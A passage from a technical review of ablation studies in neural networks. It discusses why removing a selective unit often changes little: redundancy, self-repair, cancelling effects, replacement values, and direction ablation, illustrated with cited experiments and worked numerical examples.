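The ski resort figures come from a two-way test, where guessing gives 50 percent, while the overall figure comes from the choice among 365 classes. Suppose a network almost never applies the label "ski resort" to anything else. If it recognizes 63 ski resorts out of 100, its two-way accuracy is about (63 + 100) / 2, or 81.5 percent. If it recognizes only 7, its accuracy is still about 53.5 percent. The fall from 81.4 to 53.5 percent therefore means that the network has lost nearly all of its ability to recognize ski resorts, although its accuracy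 drops by only about a third. Its margin above guessing shrinks from 31.4 points to 3.5.

Bau and colleagues also did the reverse experiment, keeping only the 20 most important units in the layer and removing the other 492. Two-way accuracy on ski resorts fell by only 3.7 points, to 77.7 percent, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell to 2.1 percent. Within this layer, the 20 units were therefore close to both necessary (removing them breaks the behavior) and sufficient (keeping them while removing the others preserves it) for recognizing ski resorts.

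The results for ski resorts were typical. When the team repeated both experiments for every scene class, removing a class's top 20 units lowered its two-way accuracy to 53.0 percent on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by an average of only 3.6 points. For ski resorts, removing some of the least important units even improved accuracy.

Classes share units. Each of the 365 classes has 20 units on its list, which makes 7,300 places for only 512 units, so the average unit is on the lists of about 14 classes. Misclassifying every ski resort photograph would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points, but removing the 20 units on the ski resort list lowered it by 0.7, so more than half of the loss must have come from other classes. The loss was small for each of them, presumably because they lost only some of the units they depended on.

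Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, chose units by their selectivity, whereas Bau and colleagues chose them by the damage caused by removing them. They trained an AlexNet to tell ImageNet photographs apart without using labels, then added a simple final layer to classify images into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. To find selective units, they used a procedure from brain imaging that compares responses to pictures of faces, bodies, scenes, words and objects. None of these pictures came from ImageNet.

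The team then silenced all the face-selective units, in every layer, and measured how often the right category was among the network's top five guesses. The ten categories with the largest drops lost an average of 53.2 points. They included several breeds of dog, as well as seat belts and cradles, which tend to appear in photographs with people. When the team silenced the scene-selective units instead, the same ten categories gained an average of 2.4 points. Prince and colleagues chose the ten categories using one set of images and measured their losses on another. When they silenced random groups of units of the same size, the losses did not vary meaningfully between categories.

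They also found that the more strongly a category activated a group of selective units, the more accuracy it lost when they silenced the group. The correlation averaged −0.57 over the four kinds of units, with losses again counted as negative. This is a much stronger correlation than Barrett and colleagues found for single units, but the groups were large. In one layer near the output, more than a third of the units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words. The result is good evidence that selectivity can identify a group of units that particular categories depend on, but weaker evidence about what one selective unit does.

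### Larger groups, and a music test

Damage seems harder to confine in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and do not rely on convolutional filters. In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) studied a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs whose 100 classes fall into 20 groups such as fish and insects. For each group, they scored each neuron by its activity on the group's images compared with images in general, and removed neurons until accuracy on the group had fallen by a set amount.

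Removing the neurons for insects also lowered accuracy on other invertebrates, and accuracy on fish, aquatic mammals and reptiles tended to fall together. Removing the neurons for one group could harm a second group more than removing the second group's neurons harmed the first. When Pochinkov and colleagues aimed for a loss of 80 percent instead of 50, the damage became much less specific. They suspect this happened because they left the attention layers untouched, and those layers, which pass information between patches, still carried a strong signal about the target group. The neurons they selected for a group made up about 12.5 percent of the total on average, while the 20 units that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts were 4 percent of a single layer.

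Strong responses may also be a poor guide to which parts of a vision transformer matter for recognizing a class. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports that, in the deeper half of the network, removing patterns of activity associated with a target class hurt other classes more than the target. At that depth, the parts that responded most to a class were no longer the ones that led the network to choose it.

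Class-specific neurons nevertheless had a measurable effect in the sound-recognition model that Kawamura and colleagues studied, which is also a transformer. It has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons. To find neurons specific to a class, the team recorded how often each neuron was active on clips from every class. If $q_c$ is a neuron's frequency for class *c*, divided by the sum of its frequencies over all classes, then its entropy is

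$$H = -\sum_c q_c \log q_c$$

Entropy is low when a neuron is active mainly on a few classes and high when it is active equally often on all of them. From the neurons with the lowest entropy, the team kept those that were active most often on their class. Unlike the class selectivity index, this measure depends only on whether a neuron's activation is above zero, not on how strongly the neuron responds.

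Besides the 22 neurons shared by angry and happy speech, Kawamura and colleagues found 26 that were specific to both classical music and jazz, less than 0.1 percent of the model's neurons. They zeroed all 26 and tested the model on 1,000 clips in ten genres. The intact model had labeled every classical and jazz clip correctly. The researchers single out an improvement in two other genres, country and pop, whereas zeroing 26 random neurons changed nothing. They suggest that the model had mislabeled some clips because it relied too heavily on the 26 neurons, much as a bed unit might lead a model to label a hotel room a bedroom.

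The music test is small, however, because the whole collection has only 100 clips per genre. A few clips could account for a visible improvement. The emotion test, in which the damage fell mainly on anger and happiness, uses 7,438 recordings and so is stronger evidence.

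## Why does removing one unit often change nothing, even for the behavior it serves?

Measuring accuracy separately for each class reveals damage that an average over all classes hides, but many single removals still do little harm to any class. Zhou and colleagues had to remove five to ten units one after another before the average class lost most of its accuracy.

Removing a unit that contributes to a behavior can leave the behavior unchanged for at least four reasons. Other units may support the same output. The right answer may outscore the alternatives by more than the unit contributes to that lead. Later layers may make up for part of the loss. Finally, the unit's effects may cancel each other or be canceled by those of other units.

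### Parallel units and a lead to spare

Suppose a network chooses between two answers and scores the right one 3.5 higher. Six units each add 1.0 to that lead, and the rest of the network subtracts 2.5. The table shows what happens as an experimenter removes the six units one by one. The KL divergence, $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$, compares the intact network's probabilities $p_i$ with the damaged network's $q_i$.

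| Units removed | Lead of the right answer | Probability of the right answer | KL divergence | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 97.1% | 0 | Right |
| 1 | 2.5 | 92.4% | 0.02 | Right |
| 2 | 1.5 | 81.8% | 0.11 | Right |
| 3 | 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.36 | Right |
| 4 | −0.5 | 37.8% | 0.83 | Wrong |
| 5 | −1.5 | 18.2% | 1.53 | Wrong |
| 6 | −2.5 | 7.6% | 2.37 | Wrong |

Each removal reduces the lead by 1.0. The first three removals don't change accuracy, but the fourth makes a right answer wrong. On a real test set the lead varies across examples, so removing one unit would change the answer only on the few examples with a lead below 1.0.

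The lead and the parallel units can each preserve the answer on their own. If a single unit contributed 1.0 to a lead of 3.5 and no other unit did the same job, removing it would leave a lead of 2.5 and the same answer. Parallel units can also preserve the score. If a later unit passed on only the largest of the six signals instead of their sum, removing any five of the six would change neither the score nor the answer, but removing the last one would take away the whole contribution.

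The KL column can mislead readers who compare single removals with group removals. Removing six units reduces the lead six times as much as removing one, but the KL divergence is about 120 times as large. Removing a group can therefore do far more damage than the sum of removing each member separately, even though each unit contributes a fixed amount and none compensates for another.

### Early evidence from small classifiers

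Amjad and colleagues removed neurons in growing groups because they expected single removals to have negligible effects in redundant networks, which have many more neurons than the task requires. Single removals would therefore reveal little about what makes a neuron important. One layer of their CIFAR-10 network had 500 neurons, and they had to remove about 250 of the most informative ones before the network lost its ability to classify, even though 100 of those 250 were enough for full performance.

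Such redundancy can weaken the link between selectivity and importance. In the MNIST networks, neurons in the second layer carried more information about the class than those in the first, but the network could lose many second-layer neurons without harm. Amjad and colleagues suggest that this contributed to the negative correlation seen when the layers are pooled.

They also call two neurons redundant if their outputs are identical on every input, because one could replace the other if its outgoing weights were adjusted. But ablation doesn't adjust any weights, so removing one of the neurons still removes its contribution to the score. Removing a unit can therefore still have an effect when another unit carries the same information. Two neurons may also determine the class together while carrying no information about it individually, if the class depends on whether exactly one of them is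 active. Removing either one then ruins the classification.

*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* tested for redundancy by removing pairs of units from a network with only 20 units in its first hidden layer. Removing some pairs did more damage than the two single removals added together. For one pair, more than half of the handwritten sixes were still classified correctly after either unit was removed, but not after both were. The paper concludes that the two units represented the same features. However, units that represent different features could produce the same pattern if the score for six was high enough to stay above the other digits' scores without one of the units, but not without both. For example, one unit might respond to the loop of a six and the other to its stem.

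The network was also small enough that removing its most important unit lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, far more than any single removal did in the large image classifiers.

### Six neurons behind the word "an"

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed test of a redundant group. The researchers searched for groups of neurons that work together in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. For each of ten million prompts, they estimated which neurons most influenced the model's choice of the next word. They then grouped neurons that repeatedly appeared together in these estimates and tested the groups by ablating them on new prompts.

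One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top prediction is "essential". Without the six neurons, it is "crucial", which fits the meaning but is ungrammatical after "an".

To see how general this was, Shilov and colleagues tested the group of six neurons on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", without first checking whether the group mattered on them. Removing the group gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. The probability of the model's original first choice averaged 0.57 before the removal and changed by an average of 0.42. Removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. But removing the group had little effect on some stock phrases, such as "to give you an example", where the model apparently has other ways to find the next word.

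The team also did the reverse. They kept the six neurons and removed all the others in the same six layers, except four that influence the model's predictions on a large share of all prompts. These layers contain 86,016 neurons, yet the median KL divergence was only 0.053.

They then tested all 64 combinations of the six neurons in the group, again with the other neurons in the six layers removed except for the same four. The table gives the average KL divergence from the intact model over 100 prompts.

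| Members of the group still active | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest of the six. On its own, it lowers the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68. But someone who removed only this neuron would see almost no change and might conclude that it had nothing to do with "an".

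Shilov and colleagues describe this as "redundant voting", in which the neurons make unequal contributions that can partly replace each other. A wide lead for words starting with a vowel probably explains much of the tolerance to losing one neuron, as in the example with six units. But fixed contributions can't easily explain everything. When paired with the layer 12 neuron, the layer 5 neuron did at least as well as the stronger layer 14 neuron. If each neuron added a fixed amount, replacing the strongest with a weaker one should have made things worse. The layer 12 neuron may respond to what the layer 5 neuron has already contributed, though the experiment doesn't test this.

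The team chose the 100 prompts from those on which the group had already passed its tests. Removing the group had to produce a divergence of at least 0.7, and keeping it while removing the others had to hold the divergence to 0.2 or less. This selection partly explains the high divergence with no members active and the low divergence with all six, but it did not require single removals to be harmless.

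Removing the other neurons first kept them from compensating for a missing member of the six. But the single removals then took place in a stripped-down model, and the intact one might respond differently. On the 8,000 ordinary prompts, removing only the six neurons did more damage than removing almost everything in their layers (median divergence 4.99 versus 3.15). Some of the other neurons may promote words like "crucial", an effect the six normally counteract.

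### When one neuron is critical

Some groups of neurons do work worse when they lose a member. Shilov and colleagues found seven neurons, in four layers, that help the model copy a name from earlier in the text. In one example, the prompt mentions a file called "Delta.exe" and later stops just before the name should appear again. The intact model continues with "Delta", but without these seven neurons it continues with "location".

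Under the same test conditions, removing one particular neuron from this group raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. If a model had been certain of the next word, that divergence would mean the word's probability had fallen to about 1 in 1,600. The critical neuron is in layer 23, the earliest of the four layers. The other six neurons may depend on its output, which would make the group more like a chain than a set of parallel units.

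How common either arrangement is remains unknown, because the team published tests of every combination for only four groups. They found groups of at most 128 neurons that passed their tests on 10.3 percent of new prompts, but a prompt counted if the group accounted for the contribution of even one layer. Only 3.3 percent of prompts had a group that accounted for the contributions of at least 12 layers. Chance also explains part of the 10.3 percent, since groups with shuffled members covered about 3 percent of prompts in a smaller comparison. The remaining prompts might rely on larger groups, or on small ones that the search missed.

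Redundancy can also appear and disappear during training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tracked attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another, in the small model Pythia-14M. Early in training, ablating two heads in the same layer disturbed the layer's output much more than ablating either one. By the end, ablating one of them disturbed it nearly as much as ablating both.

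### Later layers can offset the damage

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total that all later layers take as input. Removing a unit therefore changes the inputs of later units, and some of their outputs may change in a way that limits the damage. Researchers call this self-repair, although no weights change.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported compensation of this kind between layers and used a simple model to separate two explanations for it. An early part of a network receives an input *u* and normally passes it on unchanged as *x*. A later part adds something that may depend on both, so the output is

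$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

In erasure, $f = -x$. The later part always subtracts whatever the early part contributes, so the output is zero with or without the early part. In self-repair, $f$ is zero as long as $x = u$ but becomes $u$ if an experimenter sets $x$ to zero. The output is $u$ in both conditions because a backup replaces the missing signal. Ablating the early part doesn't change the output in either case, but the network uses the early part's signal only in self-repair.

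Models can compensate for a removed component, which is called self-repair, but they seem to do so imperfectly. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) traced part of this effect to normalization, a step that rescales the running total of the components' outputs to a standard size and so enlarges the remaining contributions when one is removed. Another part came from a few late neurons that counteract an earlier component, and do so less when it is removed. The paper concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala and colleagues, 2026) found that layers also reduce the effect of the layers immediately before them.

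Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the later components oppose the earlier signal all the time, and that an ablation reveals this opposition rather than triggering it. Suppose an early neuron adds 4.0 to the right answer's score and a later one always subtracts a quarter of that, leaving a net gain of 3.0. If the early neuron is removed, the later one has nothing to subtract, so the score falls by 3.0 instead of 4.0. The later neuron therefore appears to have compensated for 1.0 of the loss.

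To test this, the team had four language models judge statements as true or false. In each model, they identified one or two core neurons that carried much of the verdict. They then moved the core neurons' activations step by step from their normal values toward the values they had for the opposite kind of statement. At each step, they measured how much various later components contributed to the right verdict. A backup that switches on after damage should stay flat at first and then jump. A component with a constant tendency to oppose the core should follow a straight line:

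$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here *E* is the later component's contribution and *own* is the part that doesn't depend on the core. The strength of the core's signal, $\lambda$, is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. The slope $\gamma$ is negative if the component opposes the core and positive if it reinforces it.

Of the 81 later components that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the core. Lines fitted to three values of $\lambda$ predicted the responses at two values in between, with a typical error of about 9 percent of the component's range. Normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation the team checked. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in this task. Ahmad and colleagues also tested an older model, GPT-2 Small, on completing sentences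 with the right person's name. Seven of the ten attention heads they could influence followed a straight line, and all seven opposed the earlier signal. Other behaviors may still have real backups, because the team tested only two tasks and, for the true-or-false verdicts, picked components linked to words about truth and falsity.

A small effect means different things under the two accounts. If a backup takes over, the ablation understates how much the network normally relies on the unit. If a later component was already subtracting part of the unit's signal, the ablation correctly measures what the network loses, even though the unit's direct contribution is larger. A unit can still matter when later layers partly cancel its signal. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one neuron made up the whole core, and giving it the value from the opposite statement removed 53 percent of the model's margin in favor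 of the right verdicts.

### Effects that cancel

A unit may also have effects that cancel out in an average. If it makes the right word more likely in some places and less likely in others, removing it can leave the average loss almost unchanged.

Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, removed single neurons from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has 250,880 of them, and measured the change in average loss on text in which the model reasons through math problems. Removing one neuron typically changed the loss by 0.000024, while disturbances no larger than rounding errors changed it by about 0.0001. The typical effect of removing one neuron was therefore too small to distinguish from numerical noise.

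Rankings of single neurons were also unreliable. Mishra ranked neurons by importance on two separate halves of the data, and the rank correlation between the halves was only 0.06. The correlation was 0.37 for groups of 30 neurons and 0.78 for groups of 100, and it stayed above 0.8 for larger groups.

Mishra then took 50 groups of 100 neurons and compared the effect of removing each whole group with the sum of the effects of removing its neurons one at a time. Removing the whole group raised the loss in 45 of the 50 cases, but the sum was negative in all 50, which would predict a drop in loss. The group's effect was also typically about a tenth the size of the sum.

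Redundancy alone would not explain why removing one neuron helps while removing all of them does harm. If neurons can substitute for one another, removing one does little harm and removing all of them does more harm than the sum of the separate effects, but neither removal helps. For the effect to change from benefit to harm, the benefit of removing one neuron has to depend on the others staying in place.

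Suppose a score should be 10.0 but the network computes 10.9, and four units each contribute 0.5 of that. The error, measured as the square of the gap, is 0.81. Removing any one unit lowers the score to 10.4 and the error to 0.16, so each unit looks harmful. Removing all four lowers the score to 8.9 and raises the error to 1.21. The changes in error from removing each unit separately add up to −2.60, but removing all four together changes the error by +0.40.

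The evidence that single neurons' effects are too small to measure this way is stronger than the evidence that they cancel, because the evidence for cancellation comes from summing effects that are each below the measurement floor. Random noise can't explain why all 50 sums were negative, but a small constant bias could. An error of −0.00002 per neuron would add up to −0.002 over a group of 100. Mishra also reports that the method for estimating single-neuron effects failed a check against real ablations, and the neuron results come from one family of models.

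Groups of 100 neurons are needed here, whereas six were enough to change what follows "an", but the methods differ. Shilov and colleagues looked for neurons that work together and measured them at the one position where they should matter, while Mishra averaged over all of the reasoning text. As with image classes, an average can hide a local effect. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.01 on one word in 300 and had no effect elsewhere, the average would rise by only 0.00003, which is below the floor.

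The effect of removing a larger component is easier to measure. In a preliminary test, Mishra removed a single attention head from the same model, and the model's accuracy on math problems fell from 60.4 to 2.6 percent. Removing a random head from an early layer changed accuracy little on average over three tries, and by at most 4.6 points in any one try. Mishra draws no conclusion from this, partly because removing one of three random heads in a larger model lowered accuracy by 45 points.

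### Removing a direction instead of a unit

If many units contribute to the same feature, an experimenter can try to remove the feature from all of them at once. In the space of a layer's activations, or of its total output, the feature may correspond to a single direction. If *h* is the layer's output and *d* is a direction of length 1, then

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

removes everything along *d* and leaves the rest alone. In the example with six units, suppose that each adds 1.0 along the same direction. Removing one unit takes away 1.0, but removing the direction takes away all 6.0, whether or not the experimenter has identified the six units.

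Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, argues that experimenters studying redundant networks should remove directions rather than single units, because removing single units systematically understates how important a feature is. Oskin built a small language model in which some units compute simple logical combinations, such as "A and not B", which makes their roles easier to read. One unit distinguished common function words and punctuation from content words such as "Nintendo". Removing that unit changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 on the loss scale, but removing the direction associated with it did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. For a unit that tracked sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

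Whole layers showed a similar pattern. Removing the logical units from any one of the deeper layers did little harm, but removing them from every layer raised the loss by 5.16. The increases from removing them one layer at a time added up to only about 3.5.

The comparison with random directions probably makes the method look better than it is, because a random direction in the model's 768-dimensional layers may carry little activity of any kind. A stricter test would compare the feature with other directions that carry just as much activity. The ratios also don't give the absolute size of the damage.

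Removing a direction can show that the network uses a feature, but not which units supply it, and it may remove other information that lies along the same direction. The whole effect therefore can't be credited to the unit that suggested the direction. Arbitrary directions also aren't always a better choice than units. In the image classifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested, removing a single unit did more damage to the worst-hit class than removing a random direction.

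### Why a null result does not prove redundancy

Removing a unit may change nothing because other units duplicate its function, or because the unit does nothing useful. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removing any of four first-layer units from a small digit classifier had little effect. The incoming weights of these units had hardly changed from their random starting values, so the units had probably never learned anything for others to duplicate.

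A unit may also serve a different behavior from the one under test. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) tested models that answer questions about images, using pictures such as one of a blue strawberry. They found a small group of attention heads that helped the models answer from general knowledge when asked what color a strawberry usually is. Removing these heads changed 68 to 96 percent of those answers to the color in the picture. When the question was about the strawberry in the picture, removing the same heads changed only 0.8 to 7.5 percent of the answers. The models seem to reach the visual answer by a route that barely uses these heads, so the small effect doesn't show that the heads have backups.

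Further tests can help to separate the possible explanations for a null result:

| Why the behavior survives | What an experimenter would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The unit does not contribute | Removing it adds no damage, even after other units have gone |
| Parallel units support the output | Removing them together breaks the behavior, while a few of them are enough to preserve it |
| The right answer has a large lead | The score falls, but the answer stays the same |
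| Later layers offset the loss | The damage grows if the experimenter holds later units at their original activations |
| Effects cancel | The unit helps on some inputs and hurts on others, or the effect of one removal changes sign when other units are missing |

The six neurons behind "an" meet the test for parallel support, because removing any one of them does little harm but removing all six does, and two can do nearly as well as the full group. For most units that researchers have removed without visible harm, nobody has tried the combined removals that would show whether other units back them up or they do nothing.

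## Why does a high selectivity score fail to pick out the units that matter?

Redundancy can make a useful unit look useless, but the class selectivity index would be a poor guide to importance even without redundancy. The effect of removing a unit depends on the size of its activations and on the weights that carry them to later layers. The index measures neither, because it only compares the unit's average activations for different classes.

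### Response size and outgoing weights

Zeroing a unit in the last hidden layer takes $w_{kj}a_j$ off the score of class *k*. For a unit further back, the slope $\partial s_k/\partial a_j$ takes the place of the weight. It measures how fast the class score changes as the unit's activation changes, with all the layers in between included. The first-order effect of zeroing the unit is

$$\Delta s_k \approx -a_j\,\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial a_j}$$

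where "first-order" means that the formula treats the slope as constant all the way down to zero.

This example uses two invented units in the last hidden layer of a network with ten classes, five of them indoor scenes and five outdoor. Unit A's activation averages 0.02 on bedrooms and 0 on everything else, so its selectivity index is 1.0. Unit B's activation averages 5 on bedrooms and 3 on every other class, so its index is 0.25. Both units have outgoing weights of 0.4 to each indoor class and 0 to each outdoor class.

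A has a perfect selectivity score, but removing it lowers the indoor scores of a bedroom photograph by only 0.008, which will almost never change a label. Removing B lowers the indoor scores by 2.0 for a bedroom and 1.2 for any other photograph, so it can affect all ten classes. Kitchens that narrowly passed as indoor scenes then get outdoor labels, and some beaches that the network had mistaken for indoor scenes get the right label.

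Activation size alone is not a good measure either. In a simple ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 makes its activations 100 times larger but leaves every output of the network unchanged. The product of activation and slope is also unchanged, so it is the better guide.

The selectivity index is least reliable for units that barely respond. Morcos and colleagues note that a feature map with no activity has an index of 0, but one that responds very faintly to only one class gets the maximum score of 1. The sum of the absolute weights in a unit's filter may predict damage better partly because larger incoming weights tend to produce larger activations.

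The first-order effect predicts changes in the class scores better than changes in the loss. Suppose a network gives the right class a probability of 99 percent and its only rival 1 percent. At first, the loss rises by 0.01 for each point that the right class's score falls, so the formula predicts that a fall of 2.0 points will raise the loss by 0.02. The loss actually rises by 0.06, because it grows faster as the right class's lead shrinks.

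### Replacing a unit's activation with zero or its average

The replacement value determines which part of a unit's contribution an ablation removes. Zero removes all of it. The average, $\bar a_j$, removes only the variation around the average, so the first-order effect becomes

$$\Delta s_k \approx -(a_j-\bar a_j)\,\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial a_j}$$

With ten equally common classes, unit A averages 0.002 over all photographs and unit B averages 3.2. The table shows how each choice changes the indoor scores.

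| Unit | Replacement | Change on a bedroom photograph | Change on any other photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Zero | −0.008 | 0 |
| A | Average | −0.007 | +0.001 |
| B | Zero | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| B | Average | −0.72 | +0.08 |

Unit B looks important to every class if the experimenter sets it to zero, but looks like a bedroom unit if the experimenter sets it to its average. The results differ because setting the unit to zero also removes its constant contribution to the indoor scores. That contribution carries no information about the photograph, and a bias could have supplied it instead.

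Zeroing may make selective units look less important than unselective ones. A ReLU unit with a high selectivity index barely responds to most classes, so zeroing it removes little except its response to its preferred class. An unselective unit's activation can also include a large constant part, which zeroing removes along with the rest. Morcos and colleagues used only zeroing when they compared selective and unselective units, so some of the damage they recorded for unselective units may have come from losing that constant part.

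They had a good reason to prefer zero, however, since fixing activations at their averages did more harm in their CIFAR-10 networks. This is probably because ReLU feature maps often output zero. If a map's activation is 0 on nine photographs out of ten and 5 on the tenth, its average is 0.5, a value it never takes. Fixing it at zero leaves the nine photographs unchanged, whereas fixing it at 0.5 adds a false signal to each of them, and such signals add up over hundreds of maps. For the neurons that Yavuz tested in a language model, zero did more harm than the average because their activations stayed close to a value far from zero.

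In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) distinguish two ways that ablating a neuron can do damage: the network loses the information the neuron supplied, and the replacement value may push later layers outside their usual range. To limit the second effect, they propose setting each ablated neuron to its most common value. They tested this on randomly chosen neurons in the attention layers of three language models and a vision transformer (ViT). The table gives accuracy, in percent, after they ablated half of these neurons.

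| Model | Intact | Most common value | Average | Zero | Values from random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 55.1 | 44.5 | 42.4 | 41.8 | 26.0 to 29.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 17.9 to 27.0 |
| RoBERTa Large | 73.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 16.1 to 24.8 |
| ViT | 80.3 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 39.3 |

The three constants gave similar results, probably because the activations of most of these neurons vary symmetrically around zero. The choice between zero and the average matters much more for ReLU units, which are never negative and can be active on nearly every input. Values from random inputs did far more harm than the constants, even though they were real activations of the same neurons, presumably because they add misleading information about a different input.

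### Sorting units by both selectivity and activation

Barrett and colleagues asked in their 2018 review what predicts a unit's importance if selectivity doesn't. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) tested a combination of selectivity and activation size in four ImageNet classifiers, using 50 classes for AlexNet and eight for each of VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101.

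They defined selectivity as a unit's average activation on the class minus its average on other classes, not as a ratio. By this measure, unit B (5 − 3 = 2) is a hundred times as selective as unit A (0.02). Their measure therefore includes some of the information about size that the index leaves out.

For one class and one layer at a time, the team sorted the units into four equal bands by selectivity. They then divided each band into four by average activation over all images, which gave 16 equal groups. They zeroed one group at a time and recorded how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

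In all four networks, zeroing the group that was both most selective and most active did the most damage. In AlexNet and VGG16, few other groups mattered. In ResNet101 and MobileNetV2 the damage was more spread out, and in MobileNetV2 the highly active groups were consistently important. The size of the effect varied widely between classes. Zeroing the most selective and most active group in AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered the rank of the correct class by nearly 300 places for bookcases, while zeroing any one group lowered it by no more than 60 for juncos, a kind of small bird.

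The most selective band contains one group of units whose removal does a lot of damage and others whose removal does much less, so the average effect is weak. Hayne and colleagues suggest that this is why selectivity alone predicts so little. It is also one possible reason they give for why Zhou and colleagues found only a weak link between selectivity and the loss in the worst-hit class.

The team also tested how much information about the class each group contained by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses only that group's activations, to recognize the class. The probes did best on groups that strongly preferred the class and on groups that strongly preferred other classes. But zeroing many of these groups did no damage.

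The first-order effect explains at least part of this mismatch. Suppose a unit responds to almost everything except bookcases. A probe can use the unit's low activation as evidence that a photograph shows a bookcase, but setting an activation that is already close to zero to zero changes almost nothing. Hayne and colleagues measured the damage only on photographs of the class in question, so they would have missed any harm that removing such a unit did to other classes.

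Setting activations to zero also favors the group that did the most damage, because its units have the highest activations on the class and so lose the most. Repeating the experiment with each unit set to its average activation would show how much of the effect remains. The average fall in rank is also hard to translate into accuracy. If a photograph's correct class falls from 400th to 700th place, that counts 300 times as much as a fall from first to second, although only the fall from first place turns a right answer into a wrong one.

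Hayne and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the grid size by hand and that the groups contain different numbers of units in different layers, which makes layers hard to compare. They also ablated only groups, so the experiment doesn't show how well selectivity and activation together would predict the effect of removing a single unit.

### The sentiment neuron

A probe can also make a single neuron look more important than it is. The best-known case comes from Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a language model with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which reviews were positive. The model was an LSTM, a type of network that reads text in order and updates a running state.

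The researchers then trained a simple classifier to judge reviews as positive or negative from the model's final state, and found that one unit tracked sentiment closely. On IMDB movie reviews, a threshold on this unit alone gave 92.30 percent accuracy, compared with 92.88 percent for all 4,096 units. This suggested to them that the unit held almost all of the model's information about sentiment.

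But other units may hold the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* by training new classifiers with and without the sentiment neuron. The table shows the classifiers' percent accuracy on four collections of reviews.

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
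| All | 91.8 | 87.5 | 91.4 | 92.3 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.9 | 87.0 | 90.7 | 91.8 |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.5 | 84.5 | 88.3 | 91.5 |

Leaving out the neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points, and on the Stanford collection accuracy rose by 0.1 points, which is too little to mean much. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on random sets of 100 neurons from the same model. On the Stanford collection, most of these were more accurate than a classifier using only the sentiment neuron. Having 100 neurons gave them an advantage, but the result shows that the model had plenty of information about sentiment elsewhere.

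Hayne and colleagues cite Donnelly and Roegiest's study to show that ablating a highly selective neuron can have a negligible effect. However, Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier each time, so it could learn to rely on other neurons. They did not remove the neuron from a classifier that had already learned to use it, or from the running language model. The experiment shows that the neuron's information is replaceable, but not what the language model would lose without the neuron.

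Text generation provides evidence that the language model itself uses the neuron. When Radford and colleagues fixed the neuron at 1, the model wrote positive reviews, and at −1 it wrote negative ones. The negative reviews sometimes contained positive sentences, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The test shows that an extreme value of the neuron can change a review's tone, but not that the model needs the neuron to keep a consistent tone, since other neurons might be enough when this one is fixed at a neutral value.

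Later work on other language models has found sentiment in a combination of neurons. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024) found that a single direction in a model's activations captured most of the sentiment, and that changing the activations along it changed the model's behavior. An earlier version of the paper, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), describes neurons in GPT-2 Small that contribute to this direction. One responds to negative words after a contraction such as "don't", and another to "however" when it follows something negative. Each seems to handle a particular way of expressing or reversing sentiment, so removing one would probably affect only some sentences.

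### When selective units do matter more

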